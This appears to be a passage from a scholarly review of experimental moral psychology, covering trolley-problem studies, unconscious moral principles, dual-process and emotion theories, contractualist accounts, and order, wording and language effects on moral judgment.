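The intention principle is the core of the doctrine of double effect. Cushman and colleagues used "principle" to mean only a factor that reliably changes people's judgments, whatever the mechanism behind it.

On the same website, 332 people rated 32 scenarios on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). The scenarios included 18 pairs, six for each principle, and the scenarios in each pair differed in one factor. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction. In the remaining pair, the difference was in the predicted direction but not significant.

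One set of stories varies the Footbridge case to separate the effects of physical contact and intention. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge to slow a runaway boxcar. Evan pulls a lever to drop the man onto the track for the same purpose. Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also happens to drop a man in front of it. Respondents rated Evan's act 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's (d = 0.62), although the two differed only in physical contact. They rated Dennis's act 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's (d = 0.29), the difference being that Dennis dropped the man as a side effect rather than as a means. In these stories, contact mattered about twice as much as intention.

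Effect sizes (d) varied a good deal from story to story, ranging from 0.15 to 0.70 for the intention principle, 0.13 to 0.84 for action and 0.07 to 0.62 for contact. Five of the six intention pairs were below 0.30. The exception was a pair labelled "Burning", where intention mattered more than contact did in the matching stories. The distinction between means and side effects therefore doesn't explain most of the variation by itself.

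### Replications

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which retested 28 published findings in psychology, was the broadest attempt to repeat the web study's results. Its samples came from 36 countries and territories and included 15,305 people, about half of whom took each test. Both pairs of trolley cases differed in the original direction, again with a large difference between Switch and Footbridge and a small one between the loop cases. Overall, only 15 of the 28 findings replicated by the usual standard.

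Smaller studies of the loop cases have had conflicting results. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, list four that used yes-or-no questions. In an early study by Mikhail, 48% of participants judged the act permissible in Loop-means and 62% in Loop-side-effect, a gap close to the one in the web study. But Zimmerman found that 89% judged it permissible in both cases, and May found 77% in both.

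The two null results are weaker evidence than they look. Feltz and May suspect that studies of this kind had too few participants to detect a small effect, and their figures support this for May's study, whose margin of error is wide enough to include the web study's result. Small samples can't easily explain why approval of the act in Loop-means was so much higher than in the web study. The level of approval for that case seems much less stable across studies than the direction of the difference.

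Feltz and May then combined 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, that compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect. They analysed three types of study separately because the effect sizes are not directly comparable across types. Within each type, they separated studies in which the agent touches the victim in the means case from studies without such contact. For yes-or-no studies, they used an odds ratio, which is the odds that people permit the act in the side-effect case divided by the odds that they permit it in the means case. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

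| Type of study | Effect with contact | Effect without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, same people judge both cases (standardised change) | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Ratings, different people judge each case (standardised difference) | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Yes-or-no answers (odds ratio) | 19.48 as printed; probably about 7 | 2.18 |

The printed figure of 19.48 appears to be an error. It equals 2.97 on the logarithmic scale that Feltz and May used, which is outside their confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. The middle of that interval corresponds to an odds ratio of about 7. Even with this correction, the effect is much larger with contact than without it. The web study's loop cases have an odds ratio of 2.0, which is typical of studies without contact.

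Feltz and May found no sign that selective publication had inflated these results. They describe three possible interpretations. First, a sceptic could say that people don't care about the distinction between means and side effects itself, and that the small effect without contact is an error or a by-product. Feltz and May doubt this, because the effect persists in studies without contact and some experiments find it for damage to property. Second, a defender of double effect could say that contact merely helps people notice that the harm is a means, just as opening your eyes helps you see that an object is red but doesn't make it red. This is possible, but defenders of double effect have not usually claimed that the distinction is so hard to notice. Third, people may respond mainly to the combination of contact and harm as a means.

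More recent work has focused on how intention and personal force combine. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), a large cross-national replication, retested whether intention matters more when the agent uses personal force, meaning that the agent pushes the victim with their own muscles. It did in Western countries. The doctrine of double effect does not take personal force into account, so a moral grammar that fits these judgments needs at least one more principle, or a different one.

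### The reasons people give

If a principle operates unconsciously, people should have trouble stating it. Hauser and colleagues therefore showed both stories again to respondents who had permitted the act in Switch but forbidden it in Footbridge, and asked them to explain why their judgments differed.

The researchers sorted the replies into three categories. A sufficient justification named any factual difference between the cases and said that the judgments rested on it. This standard was generous, because the difference did not have to be a good moral reason. It was enough to say that Frank pushes someone and Denise does not. An insufficient justification named no such difference. Some people wrote that they had a gut feeling. Others defended Switch by counting lives and condemned Footbridge because killing is wrong, without saying why the same consideration did not decide both cases.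 The researchers set aside blank replies and those that added assumptions to the story, such as that a man's body could not stop a train.

They set aside 267 of the 597 replies on these grounds. Of the remaining 330 people, 30% gave a sufficient justification. The rate was somewhat higher among people who had read moral philosophy (41%) than among those who had not (27%).

The loop cases required a different procedure, because only 5.8% of people who saw both in one session judged them differently. The researchers wrote to people who had seen only one of the cases and had either forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's, and asked them about the other case an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who answered, 68 now permitted Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. The researchers set aside 45 of the 68 explanations, and three of the remaining 23 were sufficient. This is the often-quoted figure of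 13%, which has a confidence interval of 2% to 34%.

The 13% is also hard to interpret because nobody asked these people about the same case twice. We can't tell how many of the 68 saw a difference between Ned and Oscar and how many would have answered any close question differently after five months. Someone who had merely changed their mind would have no principle to report, conscious or unconscious.

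Cushman and colleagues provide better evidence because they asked for reasons in the same way for all three principles. They coded 526 explanations, some of which fell into more than one category.

| Explanation | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit their own judgments | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Said they were unsure how to explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
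| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts or said they had made a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third could explain judgments that followed the intention principle. The difference remained when Cushman and colleagues controlled for the size of the gap in ratings, so intention's smaller effect on ratings was not the only reason people had trouble explaining those judgments.

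People could often identify physical contact as what had influenced their judgment, but some then rejected it as a reason. One respondent who had judged pushing more harshly than pulling a line wrote that the view "is hard to justify now". This does not fit well with the idea that people consciously apply a principle and then report it. It seems more plausible that they judged first, then looked for what had influenced them, and did not like what they found.

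These results support the distinction between operative and express principles, but they complicate the comparison with grammar. Native speakers are unable to state most of the rules of their language, and this inability is about equal across those rules. Some moral principles, however, are easy to state and others are not. Cushman and colleagues took this difference as evidence that several systems contribute to moral judgment, and contrasted their view with Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism.

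### From missing reasons to unconscious principles

Hauser and colleagues argue that people's judgments vary with a feature of the case but people cannot cite that feature, so a principle concerning it must operate outside awareness. They consider whether people would have recognised the right principle on a list, but think this would prove little, since people might pick it only because it fitted a judgment they had already made.

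In his commentary on the chapter by Hauser and colleagues, Jesse Prinz objects that an inability to justify a judgment is evidence of unconscious rules only if those rules are the sort of thing that would justify it. He suggests that people may consciously hold two rules, that intentional killing is horrible and that letting someone die is pretty bad, and that the stronger rule usually prevails. The rule against killing prevails in Footbridge because the case is a vivid, typical killing, while the rule about helping prevails in Switch, a less typical killing. In Loop-means, Ned needs the man to be hit, which makes the case more like a typical killing than Loop-side-effect is. Prinz also suggests that people are less willing to permit Oscar's act than Denise's because the sentence introducing the victim is twice as long in Oscar's story, which draws attention to the victim.

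Prinz's objection exposes a weakness in the scoring. A person who wrote that five lives outweigh one in Switch, but that killing is wrong in Footbridge, was marked "insufficient". If Prinz is right, that person accurately reported both rules and left out only why one overrode the other.

However, a theory of moral judgment has to explain what the person left out. On Prinz's account, people's sense of what counts as a typical killing depends on whether the victim's death is part of the plan, though most people can't say so. He has moved the unconscious part from the rule to the concept of killing in the rule. This may describe the mind better than Mikhail's account does, and it requires no innate moral faculty. But an interviewer who collected only the rules people state still couldn't predict their judgments of Ned and Oscar.

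Ron Mallon argues that the reasons people give for their judgments do not support a specialised moral faculty. If people invent these reasons afterwards, the reasons are not evidence of how they reached their judgments. If people do have some insight into the process, their mixture of counting lives and forbidding killing suggests that several mechanisms compete, rather than that one faculty applies one principle.

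A process can be unconscious without being a grammar. Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008), in *The psychology of moral reasoning*, point out that all reasoning is largely unconscious, even when people are aware of the premises and the conclusion. They also complain that the moral grammar theory is hard to test because its supporters have formulated so few of the rules. The gap between people's judgments and their justifications is good evidence that interviews are a poor way to discover operative principles, but it provides little evidence about what form those principles take.

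### Moral dumbfounding

In a well-known demonstration of moral dumbfounding, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with precautions and without harm to either. Many people insisted that it was wrong but ran out of reasons. Haidt concluded that quick intuitions produce moral judgments and that people mostly reason afterwards to defend them.

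Cushman and colleagues think Haidt's findings about incest show less than their own method does. Haidt asked people why incest is wrong, but nothing in their answers required a more complicated principle than "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex", which they could state. They couldn't give a further reason for the principle. Someone who says that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions might be equally stuck if asked why. For the linguistic analogy, the important failure is being unable to state the principle at all, and only carefully matched cases can reveal it.

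In 2015 the psychologist Edward Royzman and two colleagues questioned whether Haidt's respondents had run out of reasons. In new studies with the same story, they found that people tended not to believe that the siblings' behaviour was harmless. A person who expects the relationship to suffer has an ordinary reason to disapprove, even if no harm occurs in the story. Once they took such beliefs into account, the researchers found little evidence of dumbfounding.

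This criticism bears on the 267 replies that Hauser and colleagues set aside, many of which added assumptions to the trolley stories. Cushman and colleagues regard such additions as partly invented to fill a gap, because people were nearly twice as likely to offer an alternative explanation after judging a pair about intention or contact as after judging a pair about action. But some people may have judged as they did because they doubted that a man's body could stop a train. If every reply set aside was a failure to explain, only about 17% of the 597 people had a sufficient reason for distinguishing Switch from Footbridge. If every one reported a belief that had guided the judgment, the figure could be as high as 61%.

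## Rival explanations of the same judgments

Mikhail's rules fit some trolley judgments well and others poorly. Even a perfect fit would not show how people reach their judgments, because different processes can give the same answers. One calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table, and someone who saw only their answers could not tell which was which.

### External and internal theories

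External theories only predict people's judgments, while internal theories describe the process that produces them. In his commentary on the chapter by Hauser and colleagues, Mallon traces this distinction to an older dispute about linguistics. On the external view, a grammar succeeds if it predicts speakers' intuitions and fits the evidence on child development and differences between languages. If two grammars do equally well, the linguist may choose the simpler one. On the internal view, the grammar must also describe the mechanisms in the speaker's mind, which may include the rules themselves.

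The philosopher Shaun Nichols applied this distinction to the principle of double effect in 2005. He pointed out that different mental systems might be responsible for its separate requirements. One system might weigh outcomes while another reacts to intended harm. In Switch, the first system would favor saving the five, and the second would not react because no harm is intended. In Footbridge, the second system would react strongly and override the first. The person would seem to follow double effect without having the principle stored in their mind.

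The two explanations predict different judgments in other cases. If people apply double effect as a strict rule, they will judge the shove impermissible no matter how many lives it saves. If two systems compete, a large enough number of lives might outweigh the reaction to intended harm, as it seems to in Zimmerman's case of killing one person to save a great many. An injury that dulled that reaction should also make a person more willing to push the man in Footbridge, but should make little difference to their judgment of Switch.

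In their reply, Hauser and colleagues accept the distinction but admit that they don't know whether the principles of action, intention and contact are part of a moral faculty or affect how people represent an act before any moral principle applies. If the principles affect how people represent acts, they should also influence judgments that have nothing to do with morality, and Hauser and colleagues suggest looking for such effects.

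External and internal theorists may want to explain different judgments. In a 1993 study of trolley problems, people preferred to save relatives and friends over strangers. Mallon suggests that Rawls would set such judgments aside as distorted by self-interest. But if a preference for relatives evolved as part of the mechanism that produces moral judgments, an internal theory has to include that preference, whether or not anyone would call it moral.

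### Dual processes and personal force

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is similar to Nichols's sketch. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) argues that automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as that pushing the man is wrong even if it saves more lives. Controlled reasoning, in his view, drives characteristically utilitarian judgments, which favor the best overall outcome. On this theory, people condemn the act in Footbridge because the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional response that the thought of throwing a switch does not.

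The theory must explain what sets off the alarm. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested one candidate, personal force, which is present when the agent's muscles supply the force that moves the victim. Pushing someone by hand or with a pole therefore counts. Shooting someone doesn't, because the force comes from an explosion, and neither does dropping someone through a trap door, because the force comes from gravity.

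In one experiment, each participant read one of four versions of Footbridge and rated the act's moral acceptability on a nine-point scale. The agent pushed the man by hand, pushed him with a pole, opened a trap door with a nearby switch, or opened it with a distant switch. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two switch versions or between the two pushing versions. But participants rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch (d = 0.40).

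A second experiment gave similar results. In it, the driver of a speedboat can save five drowning swimmers only by getting rid of a passenger who can't swim. Participants rated the driver's action on Cushman and colleagues' seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more permissible. The average ratings were 2.28 for pushing the passenger by hand, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger falls off the back. Greene and colleagues conclude that the effect of physical contact in Cushman and colleagues' earlier study was really an effect of personal force.

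Mikhail's rules have trouble explaining these results. Whether the agent uses a pole or a trap door, the collision with the trolley is a battery and the means of saving the five, so both acts are impermissible and the rules give no reason to judge one more harshly. Counting the push as an additional battery would not explain the difference, because opening the trap door also harms the man by dropping him onto the track. A defender of the rules would have to add one about muscular force, or about how directly the agent inflicts the harm.

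Greene and colleagues then tested whether personal force matters when the harm is a side effect. They used both loop cases and two new stories. In the new stories, the agent has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in the way. In one, the agent pushes the man off to get past, and in the other, the agent runs across and knocks him off as a side effect. Participants rated only the deliberate push significantly less acceptable than the other cases. They rated knocking the man off as acceptable as either loop case, even though it involved direct physical force.

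The experiment found no difference between Loop-means and Loop-side-effect, unlike the web study. Greene and colleagues blame the wording of the web study, which called Ned's victim, but not Oscar's, a "heavy object". The wording may well have mattered, but the null result is weaker evidence than they suggest. They put their chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) at 97%. With 152 people judging one case and 74 the other, a standard calculation gives about 30%, and only about 60% for an effect as large as the one in the web study.

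Their reanalysis of 19 stories from Cushman and colleagues' study is more informative. The table shows average ratings on the seven-point scale.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |

The distinction between means and side effects mattered in both rows, but more than twice as much when the agent used personal force. Personal force made acts less acceptable only when the harm was a means. The estimate for harm as a means with personal force comes from only three stories, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. However, Feltz and May found a similar pattern for contact across many more studies.

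However, personal force and intention don't explain all the judgments. Pushing the man off the footbridge to reach the switch involves both, yet participants found it about as acceptable as dropping a man through a trap door to stop the trolley. Greene and colleagues suggest that people object less to removing an obstacle than to using a person's body.

These experiments are better evidence about which features matter than about dual processes. Greene holds that the dual-process theory could be right even if the distinction between personal and impersonal harm is wrong, and vice versa. Greene and colleagues propose that a mental system for planning movements checks for plans that achieve a harmful goal through personal force, and rejects them. Such a check would be an unconscious rule about goals and means. The results therefore count against Mikhail's rules, which resemble legal ones, but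 are compatible with a moral grammar that has different rules.

### Emotions as judgments

Greene holds that an emotion can cause a moral judgment. Prinz, in his commentary on Hauser and colleagues, goes further and holds that the emotion is part of the judgment. In his view, to think that stealing is wrong is to have a lasting disposition, which he calls a sentiment, to feel angry when others steal and guilty when you steal yourself. When you see a theft, you recognise it as stealing, and this triggers the emotion. Your judgment that the theft was wrong consists of the emotion together with your representation of the act.

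Prinz also explains how children could acquire these sentiments without an innate moral faculty. When a parent punishes a child, the child feels sad at the threat to their attachment and comes to associate the sadness with the punished act. The sadness becomes guilt when the child also wants to repair the damage. Children also copy their parents' anger, so they can learn to condemn acts they have never attempted, such as murder. This learning requires the abilities to classify actions, feel sad and imitate emotions, none of which is specific to morality.

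A researcher could test this view against Mikhail's by making an act's description more vivid while keeping its causes, means and side effects the same. For example, the Switch case might include a long account of the victim's last moments. Under Mikhail's rules, the act would still be permissible. Prinz predicts that people would be less willing to permit it, and that the change would be smaller in psychopaths, whose emotions are generally weaker.

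Some evidence suggests that emotions influence moral judgments. In a 2006 experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno, which Greene and colleagues cite, changing the emotional context changed people's moral judgments. But a defender of moral grammar can treat mood as part of moral performance. To support Prinz over Mikhail, an experiment has to show that emotion is part of the ordinary process of judging and doesn't merely disturb it.

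Hauser and colleagues object that people can feel anger at a stubbed toe or disgust at the sight of blood without making a moral judgment. They also argue that Prinz has merely renamed the moral faculty. On his account, something must take in a description of an act and produce an emotion in response to some acts but not others, and they would call that a moral faculty.

This is a fair point about the structure of the two theories, but the disagreement remains. Positing a set of learned attitudes towards stealing, killing and lying assumes much less than positing an innate, specialised system. The reply does show that an emotional theory also needs an account of which features of an act trigger the emotion.

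### Patients with frontal damage

Brain damage offers a way to test whether emotion contributes to moral judgment. In their chapter, Hauser and colleagues describe a strong version of their model, in which the moral faculty judges an act before any emotion arises. If this version is right, they predict that a person whose emotional circuits were switched off would behave badly but still make normal moral judgments.

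Hauser, Young and Cushman helped to test this in a 2007 study led by Michael Koenigs. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to six people who, as adults, had suffered damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This area of the frontal lobes helps connect emotion to decisions, and patients with such damage react less to emotional pictures and memories and show less regret. The researchers compared the six with healthy people and with people who had other brain damage.

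The six patients were more willing than the comparison groups to approve emotionally charged harms that produced a better overall result, such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five people. Their judgments were normal for dilemmas without such personal harm and for choices unrelated to morality. Among the emotionally charged dilemmas, they differed from the comparison groups only on difficult ones, where people in those groups disagreed with one another.

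This result contradicts the prediction. Hauser and colleagues respond that, in a narrow range of cases, emotion may shape the information that enters the moral faculty. That is possible, but they would then have to give up the claim that emotion always comes after judgment. Nichols's sketch explains the pattern more directly, because the damage could have weakened the reaction to intended harm while leaving the weighing of outcomes intact.

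The result is also difficult for Prinz. If moral judgments consist partly of emotions, people with weaker emotions should condemn all sorts of acts less strongly, but the patients made normal judgments about many of them. Prinz could answer that their emotions were reduced, not absent, and that a weak reaction is enough when nothing opposes it. The patients had also grown up with healthy brains, so they may have remembered rules they had learned with the help of emotion. The study provides good evidence that emotion affects some judgments, but with only six patients it can't settle what a moral judgment is made of.

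### The dispute over a moral faculty

Mallon and Prinz interpret the clinical evidence differently. If people had a specialised moral faculty, some injury should damage only that faculty. Neither knew of such a case. Psychopaths, for instance, have trouble with moral rules, but they also have trouble recognising emotions in faces and voices, and make more errors in mazes.

In their reply, Hauser and colleagues say that earlier researchers had not given these groups the right tests. Studies of frontal patients had mostly scored the reasons patients gave for their answers, and studies of psychopaths had asked them to distinguish moral rules from conventions such as etiquette. Neither method shows how people judge a difficult dilemma. Hauser and colleagues add that a moral faculty might have several parts that can fail separately. Some patients with writing disorders have trouble with vowels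 and others with consonants, and researchers don't conclude from this that there is no language faculty.

They also agree with their critics that analysing an act's causes and intentions is not specific to morality, and claim only that something specialised combines the results into a verdict. As a parallel in language, they cite an experiment in which babies less than two days old did not prefer human speech to rhesus monkey calls, which suggests that early speech perception uses general hearing mechanisms.

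This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of a moral faculty, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If the faculty relies on general abilities and its parts can fail separately, almost any pattern of damage is compatible with the hypothesis. Widespread agreement on dilemmas doesn't help test it either, because, as Mallon notes, many mechanisms working together could produce the same agreement as a single mechanism.

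The cognitive scientists Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob raised related doubts in a 2007 critique of universal moral grammar. They asked whether moral competence is a separate module, whether it has the hierarchical structure of a grammar, and whether moral diversity comes from different settings of shared principles. They concluded that concepts from formal grammar are of limited value in studying moral judgment. In the title of their reply, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser accused them of throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub. Dupoux and Jacob asked in the title of their response whether this reply was "sounding the retreat".

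The question also applies to the reply to Mallon and Prinz. Hauser and colleagues conclude there that research is far from settling whether the linguistic analogy holds, and they defend the analogy largely for the questions it raises. That defense supports the weak version, which few critics reject. The strong version still needs evidence that distinguishes a moral faculty from a collection of general mechanisms.

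### Working out what people would agree to

Contractualist theories start from cooperation, promises and sharing, which the theories so far barely cover. Sydney Levine, who also led the 2018 tests of Mikhail's act trees, has developed the idea that people often judge an act by asking what those affected would agree to. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, presents the most general version of this idea, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published commentaries on it in June 2026.

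In their view, the ideal way to make a decision that affects several people would be for all of them to negotiate. Because this takes too much time and effort, people use shortcuts. They can imagine how a negotiation would go or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can also agree on general rules, or on how much weight to give each person's welfare, instead of negotiating each case. Such a theory is "resource-rational" because it assumes that people balance the accuracy of a method against the time and effort it takes.

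Levine and colleagues illustrate the ideal with the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, compared with what each would get if they failed to agree. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first person gets x tokens, the product of their gains is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. The first person then gets $5 and the second $10. Giving all the tokens to the second person would produce a larger total, $20 instead of $15, but the first person would have no reason to agree.

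A 2024 experiment tested the shortcut of imagining a negotiation, which Levine and colleagues call virtual bargaining. Participants read about someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbor's house blue while the neighbor could not be reached. Participants tended to find this permissible if the neighbor would receive a large enough share of the money. A model of virtual bargaining fitted their judgments better than models based on fixed rules or on total welfare.

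Mikhail's rules don't predict this pattern. Painting a house is neither battery nor homicide, so the residual permission principle would allow it whatever the neighbor received. Adding a rule against altering other people's property wouldn't solve the problem, because the painting would then be a prohibited means of earning the money, regardless of the neighbor's share.

But the two theories may be partly compatible. Mikhail's definition of battery already depends on consent, and his self-preservation principle specifies when to assume that consent is missing. A similar rule could forbid altering someone's property without actual or hypothetical consent. People would then use virtual bargaining to work out whether the neighbor would consent. This would preserve a rule, but applying it would mostly require thinking about another person's interests, which no list of prohibited acts can replace.

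Another shortcut is universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Suppose someone wants to cut across a lawn. A single crossing does no harm, but the grass would die if everyone who wanted to cross did so. On Mikhail's account, the verdict depends on the act's own causes and effects, so the number of other people who want to cross shouldn't matter. Universalisation implies that this number matters even if the others all stay on the path. Levine and colleagues report that in experiments published from 2020 onwards, many people spontaneously made judgments that fit this reasoning.

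The theory also offers an explanation of exceptions. If rules store the results of past agreements, people should reconsider them when a situation is unusual or the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. Mikhail, by contrast, has to write each exception into the rule. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that, as the stakes rose, more people used a more demanding method instead of following a general rule. The evidence for the same pattern in language models was mixed.

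Contractualism explains the trolley cases less well. If the six people bargained after learning where they would be standing, the one would refuse to die in both Switch and Footbridge. If they bargained before learning this, each would have a five-in-six chance of being among the five, so all could reasonably accept both sacrifices. Neither negotiation explains why people judge the cases differently. Levine and colleagues can appeal to a stored rule against certain kinds of harm, but they would need to explain why people would have agreed to a rule that distinguishes means from side effects.

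They acknowledge other limits. The theory doesn't explain why people condemn acts without victims, such as consensual incest, or why parents feel obliged to care for their children. It also has trouble with the case of a desperate worker who accepts very low pay in terrible conditions. Both sides gain from the deal, but many people still think it is wrong.

Commentators have questioned both the theory's scope and its advantage over rivals. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds judgments about animals and future generations to the list of difficulties, and argues that rule-based and consequentialist theories can explain more than Levine and colleagues allow. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, point out that a theorist could treat the same shortcuts as low-effort ways of achieving another goal, such as the best overall consequences.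 *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) cites the persistence of simple, habitual judgments as a sign that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use.

In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues say that the commentaries helped clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise some of their ideas. The theory also needs more exact predictions, because a supporter who can choose freely between imagined bargains, welfare weights and stored rules can explain almost any judgment after the fact. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began to address this problem in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* by working towards a probabilistic model of virtual bargaining.

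### When an external theory is enough

A value learner that only has to predict judgments about runaway trolleys doesn't need to know which of these theories is true. It can use whatever principles fit best. But the choice of theory can matter when the learner meets a new kind of case, because theories that predict the same judgments about the old cases may predict different ones about the new case.

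Suppose an engineer trains a system on thousands of judgments about Switch and Footbridge. The system could fit them by learning that people object to harm as a means, to harm inflicted with muscular force, or to harm that is vivid and upsetting. More judgments about the same two cases would not distinguish these explanations, because all three features are present in Footbridge and weak or absent in Switch. The differences would matter if the system later controlled machinery, because a system that had learned only to avoid muscular force might harm a person as a means whenever it could do so by remote control.

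The engineer could add cases that separate the theories, such as the trap door and the painted house. This would rule out some explanations, and in practice a varied set of cases is much safer than many similar ones. An external theory is then enough wherever new cases resemble those in the set. But which cases resemble one another depends on which features matter to people, and the theories differ on that. Opening a trap door is like throwing a switch if the feature that matters is muscular force, but like pushing a man off a bridge if it is the victim's role in the plan.

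## Separating moral knowledge from error

A theory of moral competence can be right even when it fails to predict a judgment, because the person may have made a mistake. Defenders of Mikhail's rules could say that the 56% who judged Ned's act permissible in Loop-means were mistaken. But if supporters of a theory can dismiss any judgment that contradicts it as a mistake, no result can count against the theory, so they need a way to identify mistakes that doesn't depend on it.

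Linguists have independent grounds for blaming memory when people struggle with nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed". A listener with a pencil and enough time can match each noun to its verb and see that the sentence is well formed. "The man fed the dog that chased the cat that meowed" contains the same eleven words, and people understand it at once. The nested version is harder because the listener has to keep three nouns in mind before hearing the first verb. Psychologists can also measure the limits of memory independently of grammar, using lists of digits.

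In ethics, several influences might distort people's judgments as limited memory does, including the order in which a person hears the cases, the wording, the language of the story, and whether anyone will really get hurt. Experimenters can vary all of these. If the comparison with language holds, people should settle on one answer once the experimenter removes the distorting influence, as they do when they can use a pencil.

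### Order and wording

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that people's judgment of a moral dilemma depends on which dilemma they have just read, and that this effect is as large in professional philosophers as in other academics. In a larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged Switch and one other case, in random order. The other case was either Footbridge or a version of it in which the agent drops the victim through a trap door. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

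| Case | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Trap door | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Judgments of Switch changed most with the order of the cases. When Footbridge came first, 45% of people rated the two cases as equally bad, compared with 24% when Switch came first. People who had just condemned the push in Footbridge seem to have carried some of their disapproval over to the man at the switch.

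Philosophers showed about the same shift as everyone else, and the study was large enough to detect a small difference between the groups. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. This shift was bigger than the other philosophers', though the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by the order. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed these findings.

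Schwitzgebel and Cushman also encouraged some participants to reflect, much as a linguist might give a speaker pencil and paper to work through a difficult sentence. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were more likely to distinguish the two cases, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. A week of discussion might do more than a minute and a half of thought, but the philosophers with stable opinions had presumably already thought about such cases at length, and order affected them too.

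An order effect shows that something other than the case influenced at least one of the answers, but not which answer is mistaken. Perhaps the horror of Footbridge distorts people's judgment of Switch. If so, the answers people give before seeing Footbridge are better evidence of competence, and the web study was right to use only the first dilemma each person saw. But perhaps Footbridge makes people notice that the act in Switch also kills someone who was in no danger, which they would otherwise have passed over too quickly. In that case, the answers they give after seeing Footbridge are better evidence.

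Wording raises a similar problem. In the same study, participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody, so both would save 200 on average. Other participants read the same options worded as how many people would die. A second story, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first story they read was worded in terms of people saved, and 79% when it was worded in terms of deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

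The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such choices may be reasonable. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the certain option is more attractive under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second story each person read. Instead, people's second choices moved towards those typical of the opposite wording, as if the first story had anchored them. This makes the wording effect about as clear a case of error as any in moral psychology, since hardly anyone thinks that the choice of verb matters. Even so, the data don't show whether a given person "really" prefers the gamble or the certain option.

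### Judging in a foreign language

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) gave trolley cases to native Spanish speakers who had learned English and native English speakers who had learned Spanish. Some read the cases in their native language and others in the foreign one. In Footbridge, 18% chose to push the man when reading in their native language, compared with 44% in the foreign one. In Switch, about 80% chose to divert the trolley in either language.

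Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since it should have affected responses to Switch too. In 2017 Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues concluded that using a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction to breaking a moral rule and doesn't make them deliberate more.

If they are right about the mechanism, someone who thinks that emotion interferes with moral judgment can say that the foreign language works like the pencil, by removing an obstacle and letting people see that they should save the five. Prinz, who thinks that moral judgments consist partly of emotions, would have to say that the foreign language removes part of the competence. The two sides could agree on every fact about the experiment, including what happens in the brain, and still disagree about which group made the mistake.

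### Hypothetical and real choices

Most of the evidence about moral grammar comes from people's answers to hypothetical stories. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared such answers with a choice that participants believed might be real. In a laboratory, 192 students each saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. A separate group of 83 students only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

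In the real version, 16% of students left the button alone, compared with 34% who said they would in the hypothetical version. Many people who expect to refuse to harm the one would apparently cause the harm when the choice was real. Bostyn and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with Greene's dual-process theory, because a real dilemma should provoke more emotion and so more refusals.

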